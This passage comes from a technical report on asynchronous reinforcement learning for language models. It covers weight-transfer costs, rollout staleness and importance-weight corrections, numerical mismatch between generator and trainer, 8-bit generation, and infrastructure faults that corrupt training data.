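A five-second transfer adds only 0.3 percent to the running example's 28 minutes of generation on eight GPUs. Transfer time matters more when steps are shorter. LlamaRL completed a step with a 70-billion-parameter model in 20.67 seconds on 256 GPUs. Its 1.15-second transfer is about 6 percent of that, while OpenRLHF's 111.65-second transfer would take more than five times as long as the step.

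Very large models can have the same problem even when steps are longer. A 744-billion-parameter model trained with Miles took about 4.5 minutes per step. The 58.3-second broadcast that LMSYS measured for a model of that size would take 22 percent of such a step, and the RDMA transfer only 3 percent, though the training run and the transfer test used different GPUs.

Synchronisation takes much longer over long distances. Jiang and colleagues measured 750 seconds to send a 247 GB model between two Amazon data-centre regions through shared storage, and 87.5 minutes for a model with a trillion parameters. Neither figure includes saving or loading the files. Sparse updates were 12 to 40 times as fast in tests that changed 3 or 5 percent of the weights. Jiang and colleagues estimate that sparse updates would make a full synchronous step for Kimi K2 only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, which implies that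 the rest of the step takes roughly three hours.

At the speed of the 750-second transfer, the running example's weights would take a little over three minutes to transfer. That adds about 12 percent to the generation time on eight GPUs. On 80 GPUs, generation could take less than three minutes, so the transfer would take longer than the generation itself. Faster GPUs have a similar effect, and *WeightBridge* (2026) notes that their computing speed is improving faster than the network bandwidth between machines. Generators can hide the delay by continuing to generate during the transfer, but they then spend longer using old weights.

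## Generating and training at the same time

A generator that keeps working during a weight transfer can also keep working during the whole update. The trainer then trains on one set of rollouts while the generator produces the next. This overlap introduces staleness, the number of updates by which the policy that produced a rollout lags behind the policy being trained on it.

Suppose the running example has 38 GPUs, 24 for generation and 14 for training. At the speeds estimated earlier, each pool takes 9.5 minutes to do its work on a batch. In a synchronous run, the generators finish a batch and then wait for the trainer to learn from it before starting the next one. A step therefore takes at least 19 minutes, and each pool is idle for at least half of that time.

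Colocation can avoid this waste without any staleness. If all 38 GPUs first generate and then train, they could in theory finish the step's 6 GPU-hours of work in 9.5 minutes, with 6 minutes of generation and 3.5 of training. But a full-length rollout takes at least 11 minutes to generate, so the step takes at least 14.5. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) add in *AREAL* that spreading a batch over every GPU leaves each one with fewer rollouts to decode together, so extra GPUs eventually stop raising throughput. Much of the gain from asynchronous training comes from giving these underused GPUs other rollouts to work on.

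### Removing the barrier in stages

The simplest change is to generate one batch ahead. The generators start the second batch as soon as the trainer starts on the first, so a step takes as long as the slower of generation and training. Every rollout is one update old when the trainer uses it. *KnitTrans* (2026) calls this architectural staleness, because it affects even rollouts that finish early. Generating one batch ahead was 1.31 to 1.47 times as fast as synchronous training in the agentic workloads of *RollArt* (2025).

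The generators still wait for the longest rollout in each batch. A queue that holds several batches lets them start on later prompts instead. In AReaL, the system built by Fu and colleagues, a new request must satisfy

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N_r-1}{B}\right\rfloor \le i+\eta$$

Here $N_r$ is the number of rollouts requested so far, including the new one, $B$ is the number used per training step, $i$ is the current policy version and $\eta$ is the maximum staleness. With 512 rollouts per step, policy version 10 and $\eta = 4$, the system can request up to 7,680 rollouts in total. The trainer has already used 5,120, so at most 2,560, or five batches, can be in progress or waiting. Setting $\eta = 0$ allows only one batch, which makes training synchronous again.

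With continuous generation, the trainer takes the first 512 rollouts to finish, whichever batch they started in. The designs compare as follows for the running example, assuming every full-length rollout takes 11 minutes.

| Design on 38 GPUs | Minutes per step | Staleness |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, separate pools | 20.5 | 0 |
| Synchronous, colocated | 14.5 | 0 |
| One batch ahead | 11 | 1 |
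| Continuous generation | 9.5 | Mostly 2 |

Staleness rises when steps get shorter or rollouts get longer. The median software engineering rollout in Microsoft AI's production run took 93 minutes, which would span about ten updates at 9.5 minutes each. Doubling the generation and training pools without enlarging the batch would roughly halve the step time, so the same rollout would span about twenty updates.

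Finished rollouts also become more stale while they wait for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures this separately from the staleness that builds up during generation. Its method, PACE, sets the number of rollouts to reject based on how many are waiting, and selects which ones based on each rollout's total staleness. In tests on mathematical reasoning, PACE improved validation results over unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the time that asynchronous training saves.

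AReaL's admission rule limits how many rollouts are in the system, so a slow rollout can still become older than $\eta$ while later ones finish first. *RollArt* found that AReaL was only 3 to 6 percent faster than working one batch ahead and took about as long to reach a given score, which the paper attributes to the stale long rollouts.

### Changing weights during a rollout

A generator can load new weights during rollouts, as PipelineRL does, so that at least the later tokens come from a recent policy. Fu and colleagues describe AReaL as interrupting all rollouts, recomputing their KV caches with the new weights, and then resuming generation. The version of AReaL that Hugging Face surveyed works differently.

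One rollout then contains text from several policies, so *KnitTrans* counts staleness for each token. If policy versions 10, 11 and 12 generate successive parts of a rollout and the trainer uses it at version 13, the tokens in those parts have a staleness of 3, 2 and 1. Fu and colleagues prove that such a rollout is equivalent to a sample from a single policy whose probabilities depend on position. The trainer can therefore compute importance ratios if it has the probability the generator gave each token when producing it.

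Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *DORA* that recomputing the cache takes a lot of compute for long texts and that mixing policies may make the rollouts worse. Their system keeps several versions of the weights on the generators. A long rollout stays on the version that started it, while other copies of the model load the newest version. When only a few rollouts remain on an old version, the system moves them and their KV caches onto fewer GPUs and uses the freed GPUs for the new version. The number of versions is limited, so an extremely slow rollout on the oldest version can still cause a delay by preventing the system from adding a new one.

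*Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a simpler approach, in which each generator finishes its current small batch before loading new weights. This works with unmodified GRPO at the small lags the paper measured.

### Dividing the GPUs between the two pools

When generation and training overlap continuously, the slower pool sets the time per step:

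$$T_{\text{step}} = \max\left(\frac{W_{\text{generate}}}{G_{\text{generate}}},\ \frac{W_{\text{train}}}{G_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

$W$ is the work per step in GPU-hours and $G$ is the number of GPUs. Neither pool waits when the GPUs are divided between generation and training in proportion to their work, which is 3.8 to 2.2, or about 1.7 to 1, in the running example. The higher estimates that include attention, 5.7 and 3.4 GPU-hours, give nearly the same ratio. If the 38 GPUs were split evenly, generation would take 12 minutes per step and the trainer would be idle 42 percent of the time.

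Microsoft AI confirms a much higher ratio of generation GPUs to training GPUs for MAI-Thinking-1. Its largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 GB300 GPUs, with 4,096 for generation and 768 for training, or 5.3 to 1.

One reason is that the generators write many rollouts that the trainer never sees. For each problem, the system first samples 16 rollouts and continues only if between 5 and 80 percent succeed. It then samples 128 more and keeps the problem if the success rate is between 10 and 80 percent. If a share $f$ of problems passes the first filter and all of those pass the second, the number of rollouts generated for each one used in training is

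$$\frac{16 + 128f}{128f}$$

This is 1.25 if half the problems pass. Filtering would raise the running example's ratio from 1.7 to 5.3 only if about one problem in 17 passed, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The model's architecture probably contributes too. Each token uses only a small share of the parameters, which limits the computation needed for training. But different rollouts in a decoding batch use different parameters, so the generator has to read a much larger share of them in each pass. Rollouts of up to 128,000 tokens also need large KV caches, and tool use adds waiting time and text to process. The trainer discards rollouts that become too old.

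Tasks that use tools can require an even higher ratio. In the *PEARL* experiment described earlier, four generator GPUs per trainer GPU were far too few. Balancing the two phases would require about 18 per trainer GPU, assuming that training took all the time not spent on rollouts and that both phases scaled perfectly.

A split of GPUs between generation and training that suits the start of a run may not suit the end, because responses change in length. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) measured different splits of eight GPUs and found that dependencies between the phases could leave GPUs idle for up to 60 percent of a training iteration. Changing the split by restarting the engines on different GPUs can take several minutes. Their system keeps workers ready for both generation and training, so it can reassign GPUs within seconds.

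### How stale rollouts bias the update

A simple example is a policy that writes only two tokens. The first chooses method A or B, and the second gives the answer, which earns a reward of 1 if it is correct. The old and current policies both choose each method half the time, but training has made the current policy much better than the old one at using A.

| First token | Old policy's success rate | Current policy's success rate |
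|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Rollouts from the old policy have an average reward of 0.3. Those in which the policy chose A average only 0.2, so an update on the old rollouts makes A less likely, even though A now succeeds twice as often as B.

Importance ratios can correct this if the trainer multiplies them over the whole rollout. After A, a correct answer has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and a wrong answer has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The weighted average reward for A is then

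$$0.2 \times 4 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0 = 0.8$$

which is the current policy's success rate.

PPO and GRPO instead give each token its own ratio. The old and current policies both choose A with probability 0.5, so the first token's ratio is 1 and the update still discourages A. Clipping with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 doesn't correct this. It stops the second token from contributing after A, because the policy has already moved far in the right direction there, but it doesn't remove the misleading signal for the first token.

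### Corrections and the noise they add

Multiplying the ratios over a whole rollout removes the bias but adds variance, because a few rollouts get most of the weight. A common estimate of how many equally weighted rollouts would be as informative is

$$n_{\text{effective}} \approx \frac{n}{\text{mean}(w^2)}$$

where $w$ is a rollout's weight and the weights average 1. For method A, the mean squared weight is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 3.25, so 100 old rollouts are worth about 31.

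The effective sample size falls much further for long texts, even when the policy has barely changed. Suppose each token's ratio is either 1.01 or 0.99, with equal probability and independently of the others. Over 32,000 tokens, the mean squared weight is $1.0001^{32{,}000}$, or about 24.5. The running example's 512 rollouts would then have an effective sample size of about 21. Using a separate ratio for each token avoids this noise but keeps the bias.

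Capping the ratios limits the influence of any single rollout, but it can distort the reward estimates. In the two-token example, a cap of 2 would lower the estimated reward for A from 0.8 to 0.4, making A look no better than B. According to Hugging Face, AReaL's optional correction caps the ratios at 5.

Stale data also interferes with clipping itself. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, point out that PPO uses the old policy for two purposes. One is to correct for where the data came from, which requires the policy that generated it. The other is to limit how fast the policy changes, for which any recent policy will do. They therefore separate the behaviour policy, $\pi_{\text{behav}}$, from a more recent proximal policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$:

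$$J(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\left(u_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],\qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Suppose a useful token had probability 0.10 when the generator wrote it and 0.15 just before the update. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the token contributes no gradient in ordinary PPO because its probability is already above 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12. The decoupled version gives the token a weight of 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5 and pushes its probability up until it reaches 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18.

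AReaL uses this objective, with the weights from just before each training step as the proximal policy. The trainer first has to run a forward pass over the whole batch with those weights to get the probabilities. In the running example, this pass would add about 0.7 GPU-hours to the update's 2.2 and lower the balanced ratio of generator to trainer GPUs from 1.7 to 1.3.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the extra pass by comparing the current policy directly with the probabilities that the generator recorded. They ignore any token for which the ratio of the two probabilities lies outside a fixed range, which was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics. Microsoft AI traced some sudden jumps in the size of its gradients to tokens that ordinary clipping leaves in, such as those with negative advantage that have become much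 more likely. It caps the ratios of these tokens at 50.

The simplest correction is to discard old rollouts. This also removes biases that per-token ratios miss, but it wastes the compute used to generate them. If a system discards 10 percent of its rollouts, the running example needs 4.2 GPU-hours of generation per step instead of 3.8. Microsoft AI sends new weights to the generators every five gradient steps and drops rollouts more than eight transfers (40 gradient steps) old.

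### Training on one rollout at a time

GRPO adds another delay, because the trainer cannot use a finished rollout until the rest of its group is complete. Hou and colleagues avoid this delay with single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), which generates one rollout per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is available. SAO has no group to compare a reward with, so it needs a critic. In the running example, the critic would add back the 512 GB that GRPO saves.

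Hou and colleagues also pretrained the critic on more data, updated it twice for every policy update and froze its attention layers, where training was unstable. Using the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt as the baseline took less compute but performed much worse.

They tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that could use Python. On AIME 2025, ordinary GRPO reached 84.2 percent before its performance collapsed after about 160 steps. GRPO with the two-sided limit on ratios remained stable and reached 93.5 percent, and SAO reached 97.3 percent. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came from ignoring tokens with extreme ratios, though the collapsed run also had far fewer steps to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, SAO scored 29.8 percent and GRPO with the same limit scored 27.0 percent. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open 750-billion-parameter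 model, used SAO to train it on agentic tasks.

### How much faster the systems are

The developers of four asynchronous systems report these results, each the largest gain they measured.

| System | Gain | Compared with | Hardware | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL | 2.77 times the speed | Synchronous systems with as many GPUs | Up to 512 H800 GPUs | Equal or better |
| LlamaRL | 10.7 times faster steps at 405 billion parameters | Systems like DeepSpeed-Chat | 1,024 H100 GPUs | Preserved |
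| DORA | 2.12 times the throughput | Synchronous training | – | Similar convergence |
| ReFlow | 2.06 times the throughput | Synchronous and asynchronous systems | Up to 128 GPUs | Similar or better |

For AReaL, Fu and colleagues report a speedup over synchronous training of 2.77 times in the abstract but 2.57 times in the introduction. They tested models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. The gain depends heavily on the baseline. In the *RollArt* comparison, AReaL was 3 to 6 percent faster than working one batch ahead, and only 1.35 to 1.56 times as fast as synchronous training. That comparison comes from the developers of a competing system and used different tasks.

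The largest figure, from *LlamaRL*, is the least useful for measuring the effect of asynchrony alone, because LlamaRL also gives generation its own GPUs, divides the model differently for each phase, can store the generator's weights in fewer bits and transfers weights directly between GPUs. Any of these changes would speed up a synchronous system as well. Gholipour and colleagues list the result with a lag of only one step, and LlamaRL corrects for this lag with importance ratios.

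DORA made generation up to 8.2 times as fast in benchmarks. If this and the 2.12-fold overall gain come from the same run, generation took about 60 percent of the time before DORA. In production, Hu and colleagues used thousands of accelerators to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with about 500 billion parameters, and generation was up to 6.2 times as fast. A 6.2-fold speedup would make the whole training step 1.7 to 3 times as fast if generation had previously taken 50 to 80 percent of it, the range they give for such training.

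ReFlow, published in October 2026, reuses recent rollouts so that fewer new ones have to be generated. When too few fresh rollouts are ready, the trainer fills the batch with selected older ones it has already used. Tian and colleagues found that repeating a fixed share of the previous step's samples slowed learning and lowered the final score, so ReFlow limits the age of reused rollouts and adjusts their share of each batch. If a quarter of the batch came from earlier steps, generation in the running example would fall from 3.8 to about 2.8 GPU-hours.

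### When synchronous training is the better choice

Synchronous systems have also become much faster. RollPacker is 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as verl, a gain similar to those of DORA and ReFlow over their own baselines, although the tests differ too much to rank the three. A developer with short, fairly uniform rollouts has little idle GPU time to fill and can use colocated GPUs without correcting for staleness. Microsoft AI mostly trains asynchronously in large runs but uses fresh rollouts for smaller experiments and debugging.

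But synchronous training usually uses some old data too. In DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO, the last update of each round used rollouts that were 15 updates old. A lag of one or two gradient updates in asynchronous training is small by comparison, but a lag of one or two whole rounds is not.

The amount of staleness that harms training depends on how the algorithm corrects for it. In 16 simple video games, Hilton and colleagues found that even a little staleness hurt ordinary PPO, while the decoupled version lost little until the data was about eight rounds old. Those policies were far smaller than language models. Fu and colleagues trained language models on data up to four versions old for code and eight for mathematics, and matched synchronous results. Hugging Face reports a default limit of one step in the open-instruct library and eight in its production runs.

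Tian and colleagues find that a lag of one version often leaves much of the waiting time, while larger lags bring diminishing gains in speed and can destabilise training. In their test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the result depended on how many training iterations passed between weight transfers. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after 160 steps, which shows how severe the damage can be, but that figure is the length of the run, not the age of the rollouts.

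A staleness limit that is safe for one run may be too high for another, because a version can include one gradient step or many, and a higher learning rate changes the policy more with each step. Microsoft AI saw its longest rollouts, usually from the hardest problems, become more stale as it raised the length limit, so it lowered the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000009.

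## When generator and trainer compute different probabilities

Even with identical weights, the generator and trainer can assign different probabilities to the same token. Gholipour and colleagues call this rollout-training mismatch and treat it separately from staleness, because updating the generator's weights does not remove it. The mismatch biases the update, can make a whole run collapse, and limits how much developers can save by generating with less precise arithmetic.

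### Why identical weights give different results

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In bfloat16 (BF16), the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each result rounds back down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.0078 after rounding. GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

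The generator and trainer run different kernels (GPU programs for individual operations), so they add numbers in different orders. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains that generation engines use fast kernels that training engines cannot use. Even the same kernel may divide its work differently when the batch size changes, as it does throughout generation when rollouts start and finish.

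The generator and trainer assign similar probabilities on average, but they differ greatly on a few tokens. In a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the largest difference in log-probability reached about 1, which means one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the generator wrote "The problem states that", while the trainer's most likely continuation after "states" was a colon and a line break.

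A mixture-of-experts model can turn a rounding error into a much larger difference. In each layer, a router scores the experts and uses only the highest-scoring ones, so if two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a tiny change in the scores decides which one processes the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a 30-billion-parameter model answered 2,048 mathematics problems and the answers were then run through a trainer. About 10 percent of the routing decisions differed between generator and trainer, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of 2 were about ten times as common as in a dense 8-billion-parameter model.

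### How small differences add up

If the trainer gives every token a probability 1 percent higher than the generator did, the probability of a 1,000-token rollout differs by a factor of

$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$$

If the errors go in either direction at random, they mostly cancel, and the factor is typically about 1.4.

Most algorithms avoid this product by weighting each token separately. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that this is an approximation. If the ratio for token $t$ is $1+\delta_t$, then

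$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

Weighting each token separately approximates the product of the per-token probability ratios as one plus the sum of their differences from one. This is sound only while the differences are very small. If every ratio is 0.01 percent above one, the product after 1,000 tokens is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. If every ratio is 1 percent above one, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11.

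Staleness adds to these differences. Zheng and colleagues split the importance ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}^{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}^{\text{old}}}}_{k,\ \text{mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{change in the policy}}$$

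Here "old" means the weights that generated the rollout. In a synchronous run that makes one update per batch, the last factor is 1, but the update is still off-policy because the samples come from $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ and the gradient is computed with $\pi_{\text{train}}$.

Suppose the trainer gives tokens A and B probability 0.50 each, but the generator chooses A 52 percent of the time. If both tokens have an advantage of 1, samples from the trainer's own policy would push A and B up equally on average, and the effects would cancel. With the generator's samples, the update favours A, although A is no better than B. If both advantages are −1, the update pushes A down instead. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls this effect drift. GRPO's advantages average zero over a group of rollouts, but drift remains because the average at a given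 point in a rollout can be nonzero. After a mistake, for example, most continuations fail, so the expected advantage is negative whichever token comes next.

### How runs collapse

The *Zero-Mismatch Reference* project tested whether mismatch alone can ruin a run. It built VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model once with VeXact and once with vLLM, making one update per batch. The vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

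The usual measurements may not reveal the mismatch. In a GRPO run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, which left the mismatch out of the importance ratio. The training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, while the estimated distance between the old and new policies stayed almost flat. The reward partly recovered, then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. Using the generator's recorded probabilities avoided the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93.

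Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, saw a similar collapse near step 300 with a 4-billion-parameter model. Around step 100, the average response had grown from 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They derive an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. They use the jump in length as an early warning of collapse.

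A late collapse wastes a lot of compute. Zheng and colleagues report using 5 to 6 GPU-hours per gradient step to train a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. At that rate, a run that collapses after 300 steps has used 1,500 to 1,800 GPU-hours, although a developer can recover some of the work by returning to an earlier checkpoint.

### Reweighting or dropping tokens

The trainer can correct the drift by weighting each token by $k$, but these weights are noisy because a few tokens have extreme ratios. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a trained mixture-of-experts model, using the exact weights made the paper's bound on the noise more than twenty times as large as it was with no correction.

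Truncated importance weights limit this noise by using $\min(k, C)$, where $C$ is often 2 or 5. They again allow some bias, but they can be enough to keep training from collapsing. Zheng and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model in 16 bits on rollouts from an 8-bit generator. With one update per batch, training was stable when the weights were capped at 5 but quickly collapsed without them.

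Computing the importance weights requires the trainer's probabilities from before the update. With one update per batch, the trainer computes these anyway. With several updates per batch, it needs an extra forward pass, like the one AReaL runs for its decoupled objective. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that this pass takes about 25 percent of the training compute.

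IcePop drops tokens with large discrepancies instead of capping their weights. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the Ling Team's report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, defines the weight as

$$M(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } 0.5 \le k \le 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a cap of 2, a token with $k = 20$ would still have a weight of 2, but IcePop removes it from the update. On a model with 16.8 billion parameters, IcePop scored 6 percent higher in relative terms on AIME 2025 than truncated weights. On Ring-1T, gradients and mismatch grew rapidly under ordinary GRPO, and IcePop largely prevented this growth. The Ling Team acknowledges that the underlying numerical differences remain and could still destabilise training.

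Fixed limits mostly affect tokens that the policy was unsure about. Yu and colleagues show this by writing the ratio as

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the trainer's probability and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. They found that the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on $p$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, a token with $p = 0.1$ has a ratio of 6.8, so IcePop drops it, while a token with $p = 0.99$ has a ratio of only 1.06. The update therefore loses information at the points where the policy is choosing among several continuations.

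Yu and colleagues instead cap the weight at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which applies the same limit to $\varepsilon$ at every probability. With $\lambda = 2$, the cap would be 2.8 for the uncertain token and 1.02 for the confident one. Their method had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks on all three models they tested. The method needs a minimum value for $1-p$, because without one the cap for very confident tokens is so tight that rounding in the stored probabilities triggers it. Leaving out this minimum lowered average accuracy from 34.8 to 29.0 percent.

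### Making the two programs agree

For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues record which experts the generator used and make the trainer use the same ones, which removes the largest source of disagreement. The trainer still computes how much each chosen expert contributes, so gradients still reach the router. This method, called router replay, halved the measured mismatch, bringing it close to that of a dense model. It slowed training by 3.45 percent and needed up to 2.5 GB of extra host memory per machine.

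Ma and colleagues trained for up to 180 steps with one update per batch and recorded each run's best average on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Fine-tuned model | Collapse | Base model | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2% | Step 60 | 61.7% | Step 105 |
| With truncated weights | 66.2% | Step 105 | 69.2% | None |
| With router replay | 71.8% | None | 70.7% | None |

Zheng and colleagues dispute that replay helps when the trainer makes one update per batch. In their tests, it reduced the mismatch but did not improve performance, and runs without importance weights still collapsed. They point out that Ma's runs were short and used a 16-bit generator, which causes less mismatch than their 8-bit one. Replay also has the drawback that the trainer optimises a model with imposed routing instead of one that chooses its own experts. But when Zheng and colleagues made four or eight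 updates per batch, replaying the generator's choices became necessary for stable training. With two updates, replaying the trainer's own earlier choices worked better.

Using a 16-bit format with finer steps can also reduce disagreement. BF16 uses 7 bits for the fraction, while FP16 uses 10, so FP16 numbers near 1 are eight times as close together. Qi and colleagues report that switching both programs to FP16 virtually eliminates the mismatch and makes training faster and more stable. The weights take up no more memory, but FP16 has a much smaller range, so the trainer has to multiply the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from becoming zero. In distributed training, all the workers must also check for overflow before each update.

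Qi and colleagues add that reweighting optimises the policy as the trainer computes it, but users receive answers from inference software, where the same weights may perform slightly worse. Reweighting cannot solve this problem, but making the two programs compute the same probabilities avoids it.

VeXact makes the generator and trainer compute exactly the same probabilities. It shares its model code and kernels with the trainer, and the kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Repeatable results help when a run has to restart, but they don't guarantee this match, because a generator can produce the same result every time and still differ from the trainer. The fixed order slows computation, and the need for an exact match rules out saving time with a generator that is less precise than the trainer.

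Developers who need a faster generator can get close to the results of an exact run without making the probabilities match exactly. In the VeXact tests, a run that truncated individual importance weights and rejected whole rollouts with a large total mismatch closely matched the exact run. The thresholds are hard to choose without an exact run for comparison, and the compute used to generate rejected rollouts is wasted.

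### When 8-bit generation costs accuracy

Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 speeds up decoding, because the GPU has half as much to read. NVIDIA's *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision* reports a test in which the company trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with GRPO for 4,000 steps.

| Generation | Training | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 0.616 |
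| 8-bit | 8-bit | 0.613 |
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 0.586 |

The generator used 8 bits in both of the lower rows, but accuracy fell by 3 percentage points only when the trainer used 16 bits. This suggests that the mismatch between generator and trainer did more harm than the loss of precision. In NVIDIA's tests, importance weights closed the remaining accuracy gap when both used 8 bits, but only narrowed it when the trainer used 16.

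Using 8 bits throughout raised throughput by more than 15 percent. In theory, 8-bit calculations could run twice as fast, but the gain was smaller because NVIDIA applied the format only to the linear layers and converting the numbers takes time.

The mixed setup doesn't always lose accuracy. On Qwen3-8B, NVIDIA also stored the KV cache and computed attention in 8 bits, which sped up generation by about 48 percent over 16 bits. With truncated importance weights and 16-bit training, accuracy matched that of the 16-bit run. In the running example, this speedup would lower generation from 3.8 to 2.6 GPU-hours and the whole step from 6.0 to 4.8. The saving would disappear if the mismatch increased the number of steps by 25 percent.

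### Which remedy a run needs

Zhang and colleagues argue that more precise arithmetic and reweighting address only part of the cause. Of the importance-weight methods they tried, only truncating the weights on individual tokens prevented collapse, and they found FP16 insufficient as well. Reducing the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch small, which suggests that it depends on how training changes the weights. They therefore start at the higher rate, wait for response length to jump, and then halve the rate at intervals of 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump, down to a tenth of its starting value. This schedule stabilised models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and added no compute per step.

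This is compatible with the VeXact results. Numerical differences may start the problem, while large updates make it grow, so removing either could prevent a collapse.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, instead found that the numerical part of the mismatch stays roughly constant and only the part due to staleness grows. But their runs lasted 40 steps and used dense models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so they may have ended before the numerical part began to grow.

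Li and colleagues also compared importance weights with score centring, the remedy that Marek and Ryabinin propose for drift. Score centring subtracts the average update that the generator's samples would produce if every token had the same advantage. To estimate this average, the generator returns its probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens at each position. At 8 bytes per entry, that would be about 17 GB per step in the running example.

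The table gives accuracy on number puzzles for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The generator used 8-bit arithmetic, kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, or both.

| Correction | 8-bit | Old weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Weights and centring | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

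Training with up-to-date 16-bit rollouts reached 46.5 percent. The test had only 64 puzzles, so the differences of about 3 points among the corrections for 8-bit arithmetic mean little. Score centring worked well with 8-bit arithmetic but did much worse with old weights, so using it alone is risky in an asynchronous run.

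## Building the system and keeping it running

A supervised fine-tuning job runs much the same program on every GPU and reads its examples from files. Online reinforcement learning adds programs that do different work at different speeds and depend on one another. Besides the trainer, a team has to build or adopt:

- an inference engine, with a router that spreads requests over its copies
- a scheduler that places generators, trainers and environments on suitable machines and restarts those that fail
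- a queue for finished rollouts, which also records their rewards, token probabilities and policy versions
- a service that starts, resets and stops environments
- a weight transfer system
- monitoring of both the hardware and the learning, including rewards, response lengths and divergence from earlier policies

Microsoft AI built a framework, Rocket, because it found no open-source one that could run asynchronous training across several thousand GPUs. In Rocket, a controller hands each problem to a "problem worker", which requests attempts from a pool of "rollout workers". Each rollout worker manages one attempt, sending text to an inference server and running any tools the policy calls. The controller then filters the results and passes them to the trainer. Rocket uses existing software for inference (SGLang) and for running the workers (Ray, a general system for distributed programs).

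### Faults that look like poor learning

The trainer can compute a gradient from any rollout that has a reward, so a fault elsewhere often produces bad training data instead of an error message. If a checking program in the running example loses access to its stored answers and returns 0 for every rollout, the run continues but learns nothing from the rewards. The reward chart looks the same as it would if the policy could not solve the problems.

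Faults in environments can also mislead the policy. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task in which the environment's own infrastructure ran out of memory and the error message reached the policy as ordinary tool output. The policy treated the error as part of the task and changed its next action, so it never found the actual bug.

Such faults can be rare per action and still affect many rollouts. If each action fails with probability $p$, the share of rollouts with at least one failure after $n$ actions is

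$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Zhou and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.5 percent, which affected about 9 percent of rollouts and visibly changed the validation curves. If each action fails independently at that rate, 9 percent corresponds to rollouts of about 19 actions. With 249 actions, the median number of turns in Microsoft AI's software engineering tasks, the same fault rate would affect 71 percent of rollouts.

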